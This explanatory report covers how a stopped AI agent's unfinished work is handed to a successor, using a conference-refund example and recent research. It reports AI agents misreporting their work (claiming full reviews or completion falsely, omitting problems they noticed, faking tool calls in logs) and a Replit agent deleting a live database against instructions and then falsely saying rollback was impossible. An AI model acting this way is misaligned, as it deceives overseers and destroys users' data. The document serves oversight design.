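| Refund to attendee 90 | Not started | $200, issued by a colleague at 13:30 | 14:20 | Conflict |
| Finance approval | Requested | Approved at 14:05 | 14:21 | Conflict |
| Friday reminder | Scheduled | None, login to the scheduler failed | 14:22 | Unread |

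The reminder needs the label "unread" because a blank could suggest that the scheduler was empty.

The provider's total is now 74, which includes a refund that a colleague made by hand after attendee 90 phoned. The ledger has 73 confirmed refunds and one unknown, attendee 74's refund, which timed out. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the timed-out refund had gone through, and could leave attendee 74 without a refund. They could also pay attendee 90 twice, since attendee 90 is still among the 46 people on the agent's list. An idempotency key wouldn't prevent that, because the colleague's refund was a separate request.

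Matching by payment reference can still mislead. If the colleague had refunded attendee 74 instead, the provider would show $200 returned on payment P-074, but the agent's request might still be in progress or might never have arrived. If it had never arrived, resending it with the original key would refund the attendee twice. The advice in the ledger to resend with the same key is therefore safe only if nobody else has made the refund. To tell whether the recorded refund is the agent's, the successor needs to see who issued it or which key came with it.

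### Comparing the systems with the request

The ledger and the provider's records can agree and both be wrong. If the agent refunded someone $20 instead of $200, both would show $20. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often this happens in one benchmark. Agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and in 393 of them the system held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed.

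Catching such errors requires a comparison with what the user asked for. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a prototype called TaskVM that puts this comparison on the screen. TaskVM runs agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing, and it shows three kinds of value side by side:

- *Desired* values are what the user wants the agent to bring about, such as a $200 refund for each attendee.
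- *Preserved* values must stay as they are, such as the venue booking while finance decides.
- *Observed* values are what the applications currently display.

A task counts as complete only when

(*observed* satisfies *desired*) ∧ (*observed* satisfies *preserved*)

A separate verifier takes fresh screenshots and makes this judgement from them, without seeing the agent's reasoning. It also looks for visible evidence that somebody made the change during the task, so that it doesn't credit the agent with a value that was already there. If a colleague edits the same item midway, TaskVM marks the conflict and asks the user to settle it.

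The verifier was not fully independent of the agent in the experiments, because both used GPT-5.6 Sol and could make the same mistakes. It also sees only what is on the screen. Yang and colleagues point out that a booking page can show a new date without proving that the airline has processed a refund.

On 36 automated tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21. An agent working directly from screenshots did so in 18, and one that planned first did so in 17. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent, which is a lot of extra time for three more tasks.

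Yang and colleagues also ran a study in which 37 people each used TaskVM and a chat interface, with three tasks on each. The researchers replayed recorded runs so that the agent behaved the same way in both:

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived recovery control (1–7) | 5.56 | 4.63 | Yes |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.54 | 4.36 | Yes |
| Questions about the task's state answered correctly | 84.8% | 73.3% | No |
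| Successful interventions by the end of the task | 51.4% | 51.4% | No |
| Median time to intervene | 85.3 s | 65.7 s | No |

People felt more in control with TaskVM, but the study doesn't show that they understood more or acted better. The test of understanding was weak because only eight participants answered questions with both interfaces. Participants were about 70% confident with either interface but got every question right only 57% of the time with TaskVM and 45% with chat, so they were overconfident with both. The timing data are compatible with anything from TaskVM saving 9 seconds on average to adding 48.

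In the intervention scores, 18 people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. This split is unlikely to be due to chance, so how the tasks were assigned or scored may have affected the result. Participants had also watched the agent from the start, unlike someone who takes over a stopped job.

### Why not to tidy the agent's history

When a fresh reading of the system reveals a mistake, someone may want to correct the agent's history to give the successor a clean account. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens if the history is clean but the mistake is still in the system.

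In their first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continue from the same point. Each model received four versions of the history, in separate runs. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished or incorrect entries that ended up right:

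| History given to the successor | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note giving the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

Successors did worse with the rewritten history than with the unedited one, even though the rewritten history contained the right answer. They may have treated the entry as finished and not gone back to it. That would explain only part of the loss, because most of it was on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why.

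The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, the researchers separately varied whether its receipt reported success and whether the database contained the change. The same two models then continued 65 tasks, with these rates of success:

| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change present | 48.9% | 38.5% |
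| Change absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |

Successors did better when the receipt was true. False failure receipts also caused duplicates. Where the original action had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs with a false failure receipt, compared with 4% with a true success receipt. In the conference job, that extra row could be a second refund. Later tests brought the number of models from two to eight, and the effect of the receipt clearly depended on the database in six of them.

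The failure receipt also stated that no data had changed, so accuracy was not the only difference between the two receipts. The helpful note in the first experiment contained a verified answer, which a real system may not have. The note was also a message from the user, which may influence models more than their own history does. People might react differently from models.

Still, the results favour keeping the original entry and adding the correction beside it. The correction should include the new value, because a note that only identified the error had no clear effect in another test. For attendee 90, "listed as not started, but a colleague refunded $200 at 13:30" is more useful than "conflict".

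### How long a reading stays true

A reading of a system's state can become outdated as soon as someone takes it. *Atomicity for Agents*, a 2026 paper on agents that use web browsers, describes how a page may change between when an agent looks at it and when it acts, a gap that can last several seconds because the model has to decide what to do. The readings in a handoff report may be hours old, which leaves much more time for the systems to change.

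No single shelf life fits them all. The report can instead explain what might change each reading and when to take it again:

| Reading | What could change it | Read again |
|---|---|---|
| 60 emails sent | Nothing, though some may bounce | Only to look for bounces |
| Attendee 74's refund | The original request, or a colleague | Just before resending, and before closing the job |
| Finance approval | Finance could withdraw it | Just before cancelling the venue |
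| Friday reminder | Anyone with access to the scheduler | As soon as the login works, well before 09:00 |

An old reading can still be safe to act on. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checking whether a record has changed at all and checking the facts that an action depends on. If software blocked the venue cancellation after any edit to the booking, a corrected phone number would stop it. If the software instead checked whether finance's approval still stood, it would ignore that edit but block the cancellation if finance had withdrawn its approval. The report should therefore name the fact to check as well as the record that contains it.

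Even when a check comes immediately before an action, the system's state can change in the short time between them. Preventing this requires a system that can check and act in one step, as with the conditional writes that AWS recommends.

A timestamp may not be enough if the successor is another agent. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents were poor at judging when to take a fresh reading, even when given explicit times. In *STT-Arena* (2026), a common failure was to continue with the old plan after the situation had changed, repeating similar tool calls without first checking. Newer models may do better, but the harness can enforce the check. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) uses read-only checks to stop agents from acting on the wrong target after a silent change. For the conference, the harness could reread finance's decision whenever someone tries to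 cancel the venue, and block the cancellation if the approval is missing or the finance system doesn't respond.

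## Who writes the report and whether it can be trusted

The report has to combine the ledger, the list of obligations and the fresh readings in a form the event manager can use. The agent could write it as it stops, the harness could assemble it from its logs, or a second model could summarise the trace afterwards.

The agent has the most information for the report because it has the organiser's request, the replies from each system and its own reasons for what it did. But nothing guarantees that its report matches what happened. It could write "all attendees notified" when only 60 of 73 were.

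The harness can list each request that passed through it, with the time and the reply, regardless of what the agent believed. It does not record why the agent made a request, and it misses anything that happened by another route.

A second model can turn a long trace into a page of plain English. It has only the trace, so it has to guess at reasons the agent never wrote down. It may also repeat the agent's mistaken claims from the trace.

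The way the agent stopped determines which of them can contribute:

| How the run ended | Agent | Harness | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops to ask for help | Yes, and it can still check facts | Yes | Yes |
| Person pauses it between turns | Yes, if it gets another turn | Yes | Yes |
| Person stops it abruptly | Only notes it saved earlier | Yes, perhaps with a request still open | Yes |
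| Budget runs out | One last message, if the designers reserved one | Yes | Yes, on a separate budget |
| Crash | Only notes it saved earlier | Whatever it saved before the crash | Only if the trace survived |

A fresh copy of the agent started after a crash counts as a second model here, even if it writes "I".

### How often closing reports mislead

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents' reports on work that software could check. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five jobs, such as auditing a billing service's security or planning a software team's next few weeks. In each, the agent must review 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief that explains how it scoped the review. The files fitted within the amount of text each proprietary model can take in at once, so a lack of room would not explain an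 incomplete review by those models.

Twelve models did each job 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the jobs. That made 1,140 runs:

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the report admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the report left this out | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but the report claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

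Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended with a misleading report. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. "Misleading" covers the last two rows of the table and describes the report's text, not the agent's intent. Software listed the files each agent had opened, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the reports with that list.

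A file counted as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in anything the agent's tools returned, even a search result. Only 19.3% of runs read every such line, and 17.8% of the runs that "opened every file" read less than half of them. An agent could therefore see one line of each file, claim to have read everything and still avoid the misleading category. Because of this lenient test, the benchmark understates how often agents exaggerate.

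In another respect, the 80.4% figure may overstate the problem. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and intricate partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary office work. The jobs also involved reading files, not moving money, although Li's agents had a similar fault when they reported success after duplicating an action.

The false claims hid real problems. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

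Reading is also hard to verify afterwards, because it changes nothing that someone could inspect later. If the conference agent claims to have refunded attendee 12, the event manager can check with the payment provider. But only a log of what the agent opened can confirm that it checked all 120 bookings for special refund terms. The harness should therefore record what the agent read as well as what it changed.

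The agent writing the report may not have done the work itself, because many agents delegate parts of a job to subagents. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation. Requiring it raised the share of planted defects found from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell from about 276 to 183 in 600 runs, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

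### Reports from the middle of a job

A handoff usually happens partway through a task, which is when several models report their progress least accurately. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents handle simulated telecom support cases and end each message to the customer with a label for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly finished or finished. The researchers determined the correct label by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the simulated system.

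Here are the results for four generations of OpenAI models, oldest first:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol* | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra* | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

*These scores were calculated after removing extra formatting around the replies. Under the strict rules, GPT-6 Astra scored zero throughout because the scoring software could not read the model's labels.

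Most of the mid-task errors understated the agent's progress. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the readable wrong labels named a stage before the agent had changed anything. This is dangerous in a handoff because an event manager who read "ready to begin refunds" might start again with attendee 1.

When GPT-6 Astra misreported a completed task, it also named an earlier stage. It never used the "finished" label in 18 checks after it had transferred a customer to human staff, or in 42 checks on other tasks before the customer had confirmed the fix. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may take "finished" to mean that the customer's problem is solved. If so, the model was applying a stricter definition and had not necessarily lost track of its progress. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did better mid-task than at completion.

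Another of their experiments resembles a handoff. In scripted tasks with two steps, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants, the agent had completed only the first step. The researchers took away the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it. The task was equally unfinished with and without this change, but false reports of completion rose for all nine models, from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses overall.

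The models may have used "completed" to mean "nothing is left for me to do", as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but the successor still reads "completed". The conference agent could likewise report "completed" after someone revokes its access to payments and tells it that the event manager will make the other 46 refunds. A form can reduce the ambiguity by having separate fields for what remains for the agent to do and what remains of the organiser's request.

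Asking the agent again is a poor check. When models had wrongly reported completion, the researchers repeated the question 820 times and got the same wrong answer every time. Asking directly did work when a model had left out its report. The model then gave the correct stage in 98% of cases, but all of those cases were at the easy stage of gathering information.

### What users notice

Complaints from users suggest that false reports are also a problem outside experiments. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a model to find accounts of agents mishandling delegated work. It found 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. Misrepresentation made up 17.3%:

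| What the agent misrepresented | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Actions it had taken | 10.3% |
| The state of its working environment | 3.2% |
| Its tools or abilities | 3.1% |
| The contents of a source it cited | 0.8% |

An agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged. Another agent said it could not send email even though it had a Gmail connection. The second kind of error could lead the person taking over to do unnecessary work or give up on something the software could still do.

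These shares do not show how common each failure is, because people choose what to post. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about their encounters with the 23 failures, the resulting ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit. Participants also considered the most severe kinds of failure the hardest to notice, so a successor's vigilance offers only weak protection.

Reports can also leave out a problem that the agent had seen. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, planted a file that ran unwanted code while agents did an ordinary data task. The code ran in 62 trials, and 49 of these ended without a final report that mentioned the problem. In 46 of the 62, the agent had written something during the trial that showed awareness of a risk. Three of the 13 final reports that mentioned the problem denied that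 the code had run, but independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials.

### The Replit database

An agent can also report more damage than it has done. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the live database. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

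The agent then told Lemkin that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, was impossible. This was false. Lemkin wrote in a 19 July post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) also reports that Lemkin recovered the data, and The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that includes "any database changes".

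SaaStr describes the agent as lying, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. It may simply have presented a guess as a fact. Either way, Lemkin could have lost the data for good by believing the agent. An accurate report would have read "Database deleted. Rollback not yet tried."

The agent's explanation for the deletion, that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, deserves even less weight. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had put a lot of pressure on the agent and even asked it for a grovelling apology letter. A model may produce a confession under that kind of questioning whether or not it is true.

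### Mistakes in logs and by second readers

A harness's report can also be misleading, particularly when the harness condenses its logs into a status. OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, marks a run as "finished" when the model replies with text and does not call a tool. Wang and colleagues found that its code defines "finished" as having completed the task. OpenHands can therefore give that status to a run in which the agent has only stopped to ask a question, much as Genkit marks a paused run as "completed".

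A status label such as "completed" in an agent's log is often based on the agent's own claim. Wang and colleagues examined 17 frameworks for building agents, and 13 of them normally relied on a signal from the model to decide when to stop. The label is therefore not independent evidence that the agent completed the task.

Software can instead work out the status from what has changed in the affected systems. A replay of 336 recorded runs compared the two approaches. When the model's own progress reports determined the status, 114 runs ended correctly, 62 ended early because a report was missing, and 8 stopped on a false claim of completion. When software derived the status from the environment, 164 ended correctly and neither problem occurred. However, developers have to write rules for deriving the status for each kind of task. For the conference, they would need to specify that "refunded"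 means a receipt exists for each of the 120 attendees.

Logs are also less reliable when the agent can tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The harness should therefore store its log where the agent can't edit it, and record tool results directly from the tools, not from the agent's description of them.

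A second model has a different weakness. It may see what it expects to see. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one mathematical proof containing an error and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model corrected the faulty step in its report without mentioning the change, and approved the proof. A model reading the conference trace could make a similar mistake, such as assuming that everyone who got a refund also got an email.

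Second readers probably do better with a narrow question and independent facts. The model that judged the reports in OverclaimBench received the report and a software-generated list of the files the agent had opened, but not the trace, so it only had to compare the report with the list. TaskVM's verifier similarly works from fresh screenshots without seeing the agent's reasoning.

The internal activity of the agent's model may also help reveal false reports of completion. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of three small open models to spot such reports. It beat the best language-model judge by 0.059 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The gain is modest, and the method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of proprietary models generally lack.

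When the detector raised an alarm, the software prompted the agent to check its claims against its execution history. This cut false completion reports by 40.6% on average. The result isn't directly comparable with the 820 failed follow-ups, which involved other models and tasks. Still, if an agent has a turn left, asking it to find evidence for each claim seems more promising than asking whether it is sure.

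### Why the agent's own words belong in the report

The best argument for including the agent's account despite this record is that the logs contain actions and replies, but a successor often also needs to know why the agent did something, what it was unsure about and what it decided against.

Suppose the log shows that the conference agent opened the venue's online cancellation form and left without submitting it. The event manager might think the agent hadn't finished and submit the form as soon as finance approves. But the agent may have stopped because the form charges the full cancellation fee at once, whereas a phone call might get it reduced. A note from the agent explaining this could save the organiser a lot of money. The harness has no field for the agent's reason, and a second model could only guess at it.

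Logs omit the agent's doubts in the same way. The agent may have noticed that attendee 88's employer paid for the ticket and wondered who should get the refund. But attendee 88 looks the same in the ledger and the list of obligations as the other 45 people whose refunds have not started.

Notes written during the work are likely to be more useful than a closing summary. In the trials by Yang and colleagues, agents showed awareness of a risk in their text far more often than they mentioned the problem in their final reports. Notes also survive a crash if the harness saves them, and the agent writes them before it knows how things will turn out or who will be angry. But Smyth and colleagues cite research showing that models' written reasoning can omit what drove an answer, so the event manager should treat a note as a lead to follow up.

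### Dividing the work

These strengths and weaknesses suggest a division of labour. The harness should supply the facts, including counts, times, receipts and unknown outcomes, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The agent should supply its reasons, doubts and rejected approaches. Each claim should link to its evidence or be labelled as having none. A second model can then look for claims that the evidence doesn't support and make the report easier to read.

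Here is how that might change a draft by the conference agent:

| Agent's draft | Evidence | Entry in the report |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunds processed" | 73 receipts, one timeout, 46 with no request | 73 refunds confirmed, 1 unknown, 46 not started |
| "Attendees notified" | 60 sent messages | 60 of the 73 people refunded have an email |
| "Checked all bookings for special terms" | Harness log shows 41 of 120 bookings opened | 41 of 120 bookings opened; 79 not checked |
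| "Refunds can't be reversed" | None | Agent's belief, not tested |
| "Didn't submit the venue form because it charges the full fee" | Note from Thursday 11:20 and a saved copy of the form | Agent's reason, with a link to the fee terms |

The untested belief stays in the report because it may be right, and because the event manager might otherwise wonder whether anyone had considered the question. The label is there so that they check the belief before relying on it, as Lemkin needed to do with the claim about rollbacks.

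A link can lead to a genuine record that doesn't support the claim. For example, the agent might cite its 13:58 search of the payment provider's records as proof that attendee 74's refund failed, although the outcome is still unknown. A second model is suited to checking whether a record supports the sentence that cites it, and a person should repeat the check for anything costly or irreversible.

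When the agent's account conflicts with the harness's records, the report should show both. The agent may be wrong, but it may have noticed something the harness did not record, such as a refund that a colleague made by hand. Choosing one version automatically would hide the disagreement from the human taking over, who is the only person able to investigate it.

None of these studies tested this arrangement with people taking over real work, so the case for it rests on the errors they found each kind of author making. One practical advantage is that it can still produce a report after a crash, because the harness can fill in the facts it saved and the agent's earlier notes can supply some of the reasons. Where no note exists, the entry should read "reason not recorded". A second model may suggest a likely reason, as long as the report labels it as that model's guess.

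## What form helps a successor most

The event manager could receive the same facts in several forms: only the things the agent changed (such as an edited attendee spreadsheet), the full trace, a page of prose, or a form with fixed fields. Two experiments from 2026 compared versions of these forms, but the successor in both was another model. The evidence about people comes from similar situations, such as returning to a display after an interruption or checking an agent's finished work.

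### Models taking over coding tasks

*Handoff Debt*, published in June 2026, measured how much work a successor repeats when it lacks information about what its predecessor did. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, began 75 real software repairs. The researchers interrupted each repair after the first edit, after the first test result and, in 31 tasks, after the first edit following a failed test, which gave 181 stopping points. Three models each took over from every stopping point under four conditions, for a total of 2,172 takeovers.

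Every successor had the original task and the changed files. In three of the conditions, it also received the trace, a prose summary or a form. The form was a fuller version of the earlier sample note, with fields such as remaining uncertainty and recommended next action.

| Successor received | Median steps (Qwen / Gemma / Devstral) | Tasks solved (Qwen / Gemma / Devstral) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files only | 99 / 49 / 175 | 46.4% / 42.5% / 34.3% |
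| Files and full trace | 41 / 21 / 73 | 52.5% / 49.2% / 49.2% |
| Files and prose summary | 53 / 33 / 123 | 51.4% / 44.2% / 43.6% |
| Files and fixed fields | 55 / 39 / 125 | 50.8% / 43.6% / 44.8% |

Giving a successor any account of the earlier work cut the number of steps by 20% to 59% and the text the successor processed by 42% to 63%. Steps include both the model's actions and the tools' replies. These figures exclude the work of writing the notes. The reductions persisted when the researchers repeated some takeovers and when they changed the model that started the work.

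The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The trace helped all three models, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, but the two kinds of note made a statistically significant difference only for Devstral. At 61 of the stopping points, the bug was already fixed and the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix. At the 110 stopping points where the repair was simply unfinished, Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with the files alone.

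History helped most after a failed test. At those points, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with the files alone and 38.7% with either the trace or the prose summary. The files don't show which test failed or why the first model changed its approach.

Changed files can also narrow what a successor looks at. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), another test of agents continuing flawed coding work, every agent inspected the inherited changes and none started over. The agents that failed mostly left the earlier mistakes in place.

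The trace gave the best results in *Handoff Debt*, but the median starting text was 87,000 characters with the trace, compared with 9,800 with the summary and 10,000 with the form. A model can still save effort overall with the trace because it takes fewer steps later. A person would need about an hour to read that much ordinary prose, and logs are harder to read.

Prose and fixed fields performed about equally well. In one task, only the fixed-field form led to a successful repair, because it named the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about the first attempt. In another, a vague entry in the form left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed, while the trace and the summary both led to success.

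### What a summary leaves out

Fixed fields may matter more as the history grows. In a small pilot for *The Agent Board* (2026), an agent moved database tables one at a time, stopped, and later resumed from either its full history or a free-form note it had written. With the history, it succeeded in at least 19 of 20 runs whether there were 10, 50 or 200 tables. With the note, it succeeded in all 20 runs with 10 tables, 15 with 50 and one with 200. In 17 of the 19 failures with 200 tables, the only thing missing was the number of tables already moved. A required field for that number would probably have prevented most of those failures.

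In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested structure more directly with HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks. In 300 of them, a model had to find the code relevant to a bug. In the other 739, which were simulated, it had to continue a conversation, a customer's order or a progress report without losing earlier decisions. Six models received either the end of the transcript or an equally long structured record of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

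The structured record helped all six models find the relevant code. It kept 93.0% of the relevant file locations that the first agent had come across, while the recent transcript kept 12.6%. On the 739 continuation tasks, the researchers also tried the full history:

| Successor | Recent transcript | Structured record | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 (44.7%) | 92.8 (52.1%) | 94.5 (57.9%) |
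| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2 (41.1%) | 91.1 (50.2%) | 92.8 (52.1%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3 (35.0%) | 89.5 (47.2%) | 92.7 (55.3%) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 86.7 (36.7%) | 89.8 (47.2%) | 92.4 (51.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 78.0 (30.7%) | 85.8 (42.9%) | 90.7 (53.9%) |
| Kimi K2 | 82.8 (27.5%) | 79.5 (36.5%) | 88.9 (42.2%) |

*Average score out of 100, with the share of tasks meeting every requirement in brackets.*

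Kimi K2's average score fell with the structured record, mainly because it scored 9.4 points lower on the order tasks. It still got more tasks entirely right, so it must have lost more points on the others. The gains in perfect scores are also fragile. With one more requirement, about reporting an order's status, five of the six models did worse with the structured record than with the transcript, although four of those differences could be due to chance.

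GPT-5.4 scored 87.3 with a prose summary, lower than with the recent transcript. Some summaries had been cut short to fit, but structured handoffs still led by 3.0 points on the tasks where the comparison was fair. *Handoff Debt* found no such advantage, possibly because a coding successor can recover a missing detail by rerunning a test, whereas a decision made in conversation may be recorded only in the handoff.

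Full history gave every model its best score, so the structured record left out something useful. But models also struggled to work out the current state from a complete history. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of tasks with the full history and in 85.3% when the researchers supplied the correct state directly. Supplying the state came close to giving the model the answers, so the 85.3% is an upper limit. The difference is still a good reason to state the current position in a handoff report and keep the history available for reference.

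A clear record also doesn't guarantee that the successor will heed it. In 19 tasks, both forms of handoff showed that an address update was complete. Models repeated the update in 2 of 114 runs with the structured record and in none with the transcript. The payment software should therefore block a duplicate refund even if the report includes a warning against one.

### What helps people catch up

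People are poor at spotting what changed while they were away. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) describes laboratory studies of people monitoring aircraft on a map. After interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds, people without any aid missed up to 48% of significant changes.

Replaying the missed period at high speed was worse than no aid at all. People still had to find the changes themselves, and the replay took their attention off the live map. A table with one row per change worked better. People could sort the rows by importance and select one to see the aircraft on the map. They took 29% longer to find critical changes with circles drawn around the changed aircraft than with the table. St. John and Smallman had designed the table themselves, but the comparison suggests that a ledger of changes will serve a successor better than a trace read from the beginning.

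The table sat beside the map, and people opened the details when they wanted them. In a different task, where people supervised a mission, they did better when new messages appeared directly on the main display. Urgent items in a handoff report should likewise be visible without a click.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily and who mostly described the agents' traces as illegible. *Atlas* (2026) argues that length is only part of the difficulty. A log is in time order, but a reader may want to compare two results far apart in the log or find out which approaches the agent abandoned.

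Better displays make looking things up faster. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about coding traces in 44.0 seconds on average with a visual display and 99.7 seconds with the software's own log. In a study of eight people for *AgentGUI* (2026), participants answered questions about what the agent had produced 74 seconds faster with a new interface.

Speed doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people in each. In the first, people used a web agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

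In the second study, people judged finished answers using different summary formats. When the answer was wrong, they recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The third study tested a new interface based on these lessons. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

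In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twenty people understood an agent's finished runs better and detected more errors with an interactive diagram of its work than without it. They succeeded mainly when they checked several sources of evidence against each other, so the diagram may be more useful for finding the evidence than for replacing it.

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a person actually returning to an agent's work. Thirty people did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet and made deliberate mistakes. Sidekick showed coloured warnings while they were busy and gave a narrated replay when they came back. People left an average of 1.31 errors with Sidekick and 2.51 with an ordinary chat window. Their combined score on both tasks was also higher with Sidekick, but that difference could be due to chance.

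The study tested the features together, so it doesn't show whether the replay helped. If it did, that wouldn't necessarily contradict the aircraft result, because Sidekick's narration and highlights showed people what had changed.

In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), people returning to a literature search also rated AI-written summaries as better support for resuming than their own notes. These ratings are opinions, and the overconfidence in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is a reason not to treat them as evidence of better work.

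### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people different reports from a stopped agent and measured how well they finished its work. The available studies differ from that in important ways:

- In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, customer service staff took over live chats from an agent. When a problem was beyond the agent's abilities, staff kept up the usual quality but needed more time. When the customer was already frustrated, ratings fell by 0.93 points. These results compare reasons for the takeover, not forms of report.
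- Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with a web agent on 400 tasks. They could step in at any time, but they had been working alongside the agent from the start.
- *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which people finished a first programming task better with an agent. Most of that advantage disappeared when they later extended the work without it.

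*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce products pass a conversation's history or a summary to staff, but finds no evidence in these examples that staff understood what they received.

*Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) proposes a study that comes closer. People would leave several projects with agents, then return after a short break and again the next day. A return would count as correct only if the person could state the original goal, explain what had changed and give a suitable next instruction. The same test could compare a trace, a prose summary and a form for the conference job, and count how many attendees each successor paid twice.

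### A layout in three layers

Until someone runs that experiment, any layout for people is an educated guess. The evidence so far favours putting a short list of what needs attention in front of detailed records, and the records in front of the trace:

| Layer | Contents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | Urgent items, unknown outcomes and forbidden actions | People miss changes they have to find for themselves |
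| Records | Ledger, obligations, fresh readings and the agent's notes | Fixed fields make omissions easier to see |
| Trace | Full history, linked from each record | Summaries lose details that a successor may need |

The first screen should be in order of urgency, much as I-PASS begins with how sick the patient is. The records can then be sortable by deadline, person or system. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a returning user should be able to understand a task without reviewing its full history, and that the interface should show when the software can't establish the current state.

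A tidy first screen could make the event manager overconfident and discourage them from reading further. It therefore needs to list what nobody has checked as prominently as what is finished. It should also include the stop instruction for any blocked action, since a reader may act before reaching the second layer.

### The complete report for the conference

Suppose the agent's budget ran out at 14:00 and the harness compiled this report at 14:25. Times are on Thursday unless marked otherwise. The first screen reads:

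| Conference cancellation | Unfinished |
|---|---|
| Why it stopped | Budget ran out at 14:00; the agent is no longer running |
| Successor | Event manager, not yet accepted |
| If nobody acts | A reminder may go to all 120 attendees on Friday at 09:00 |
| Unknown outcome | Attendee 74's $200 refund may have failed, gone through or still be in progress |
| Do not | Refund attendee 74 with a new key |
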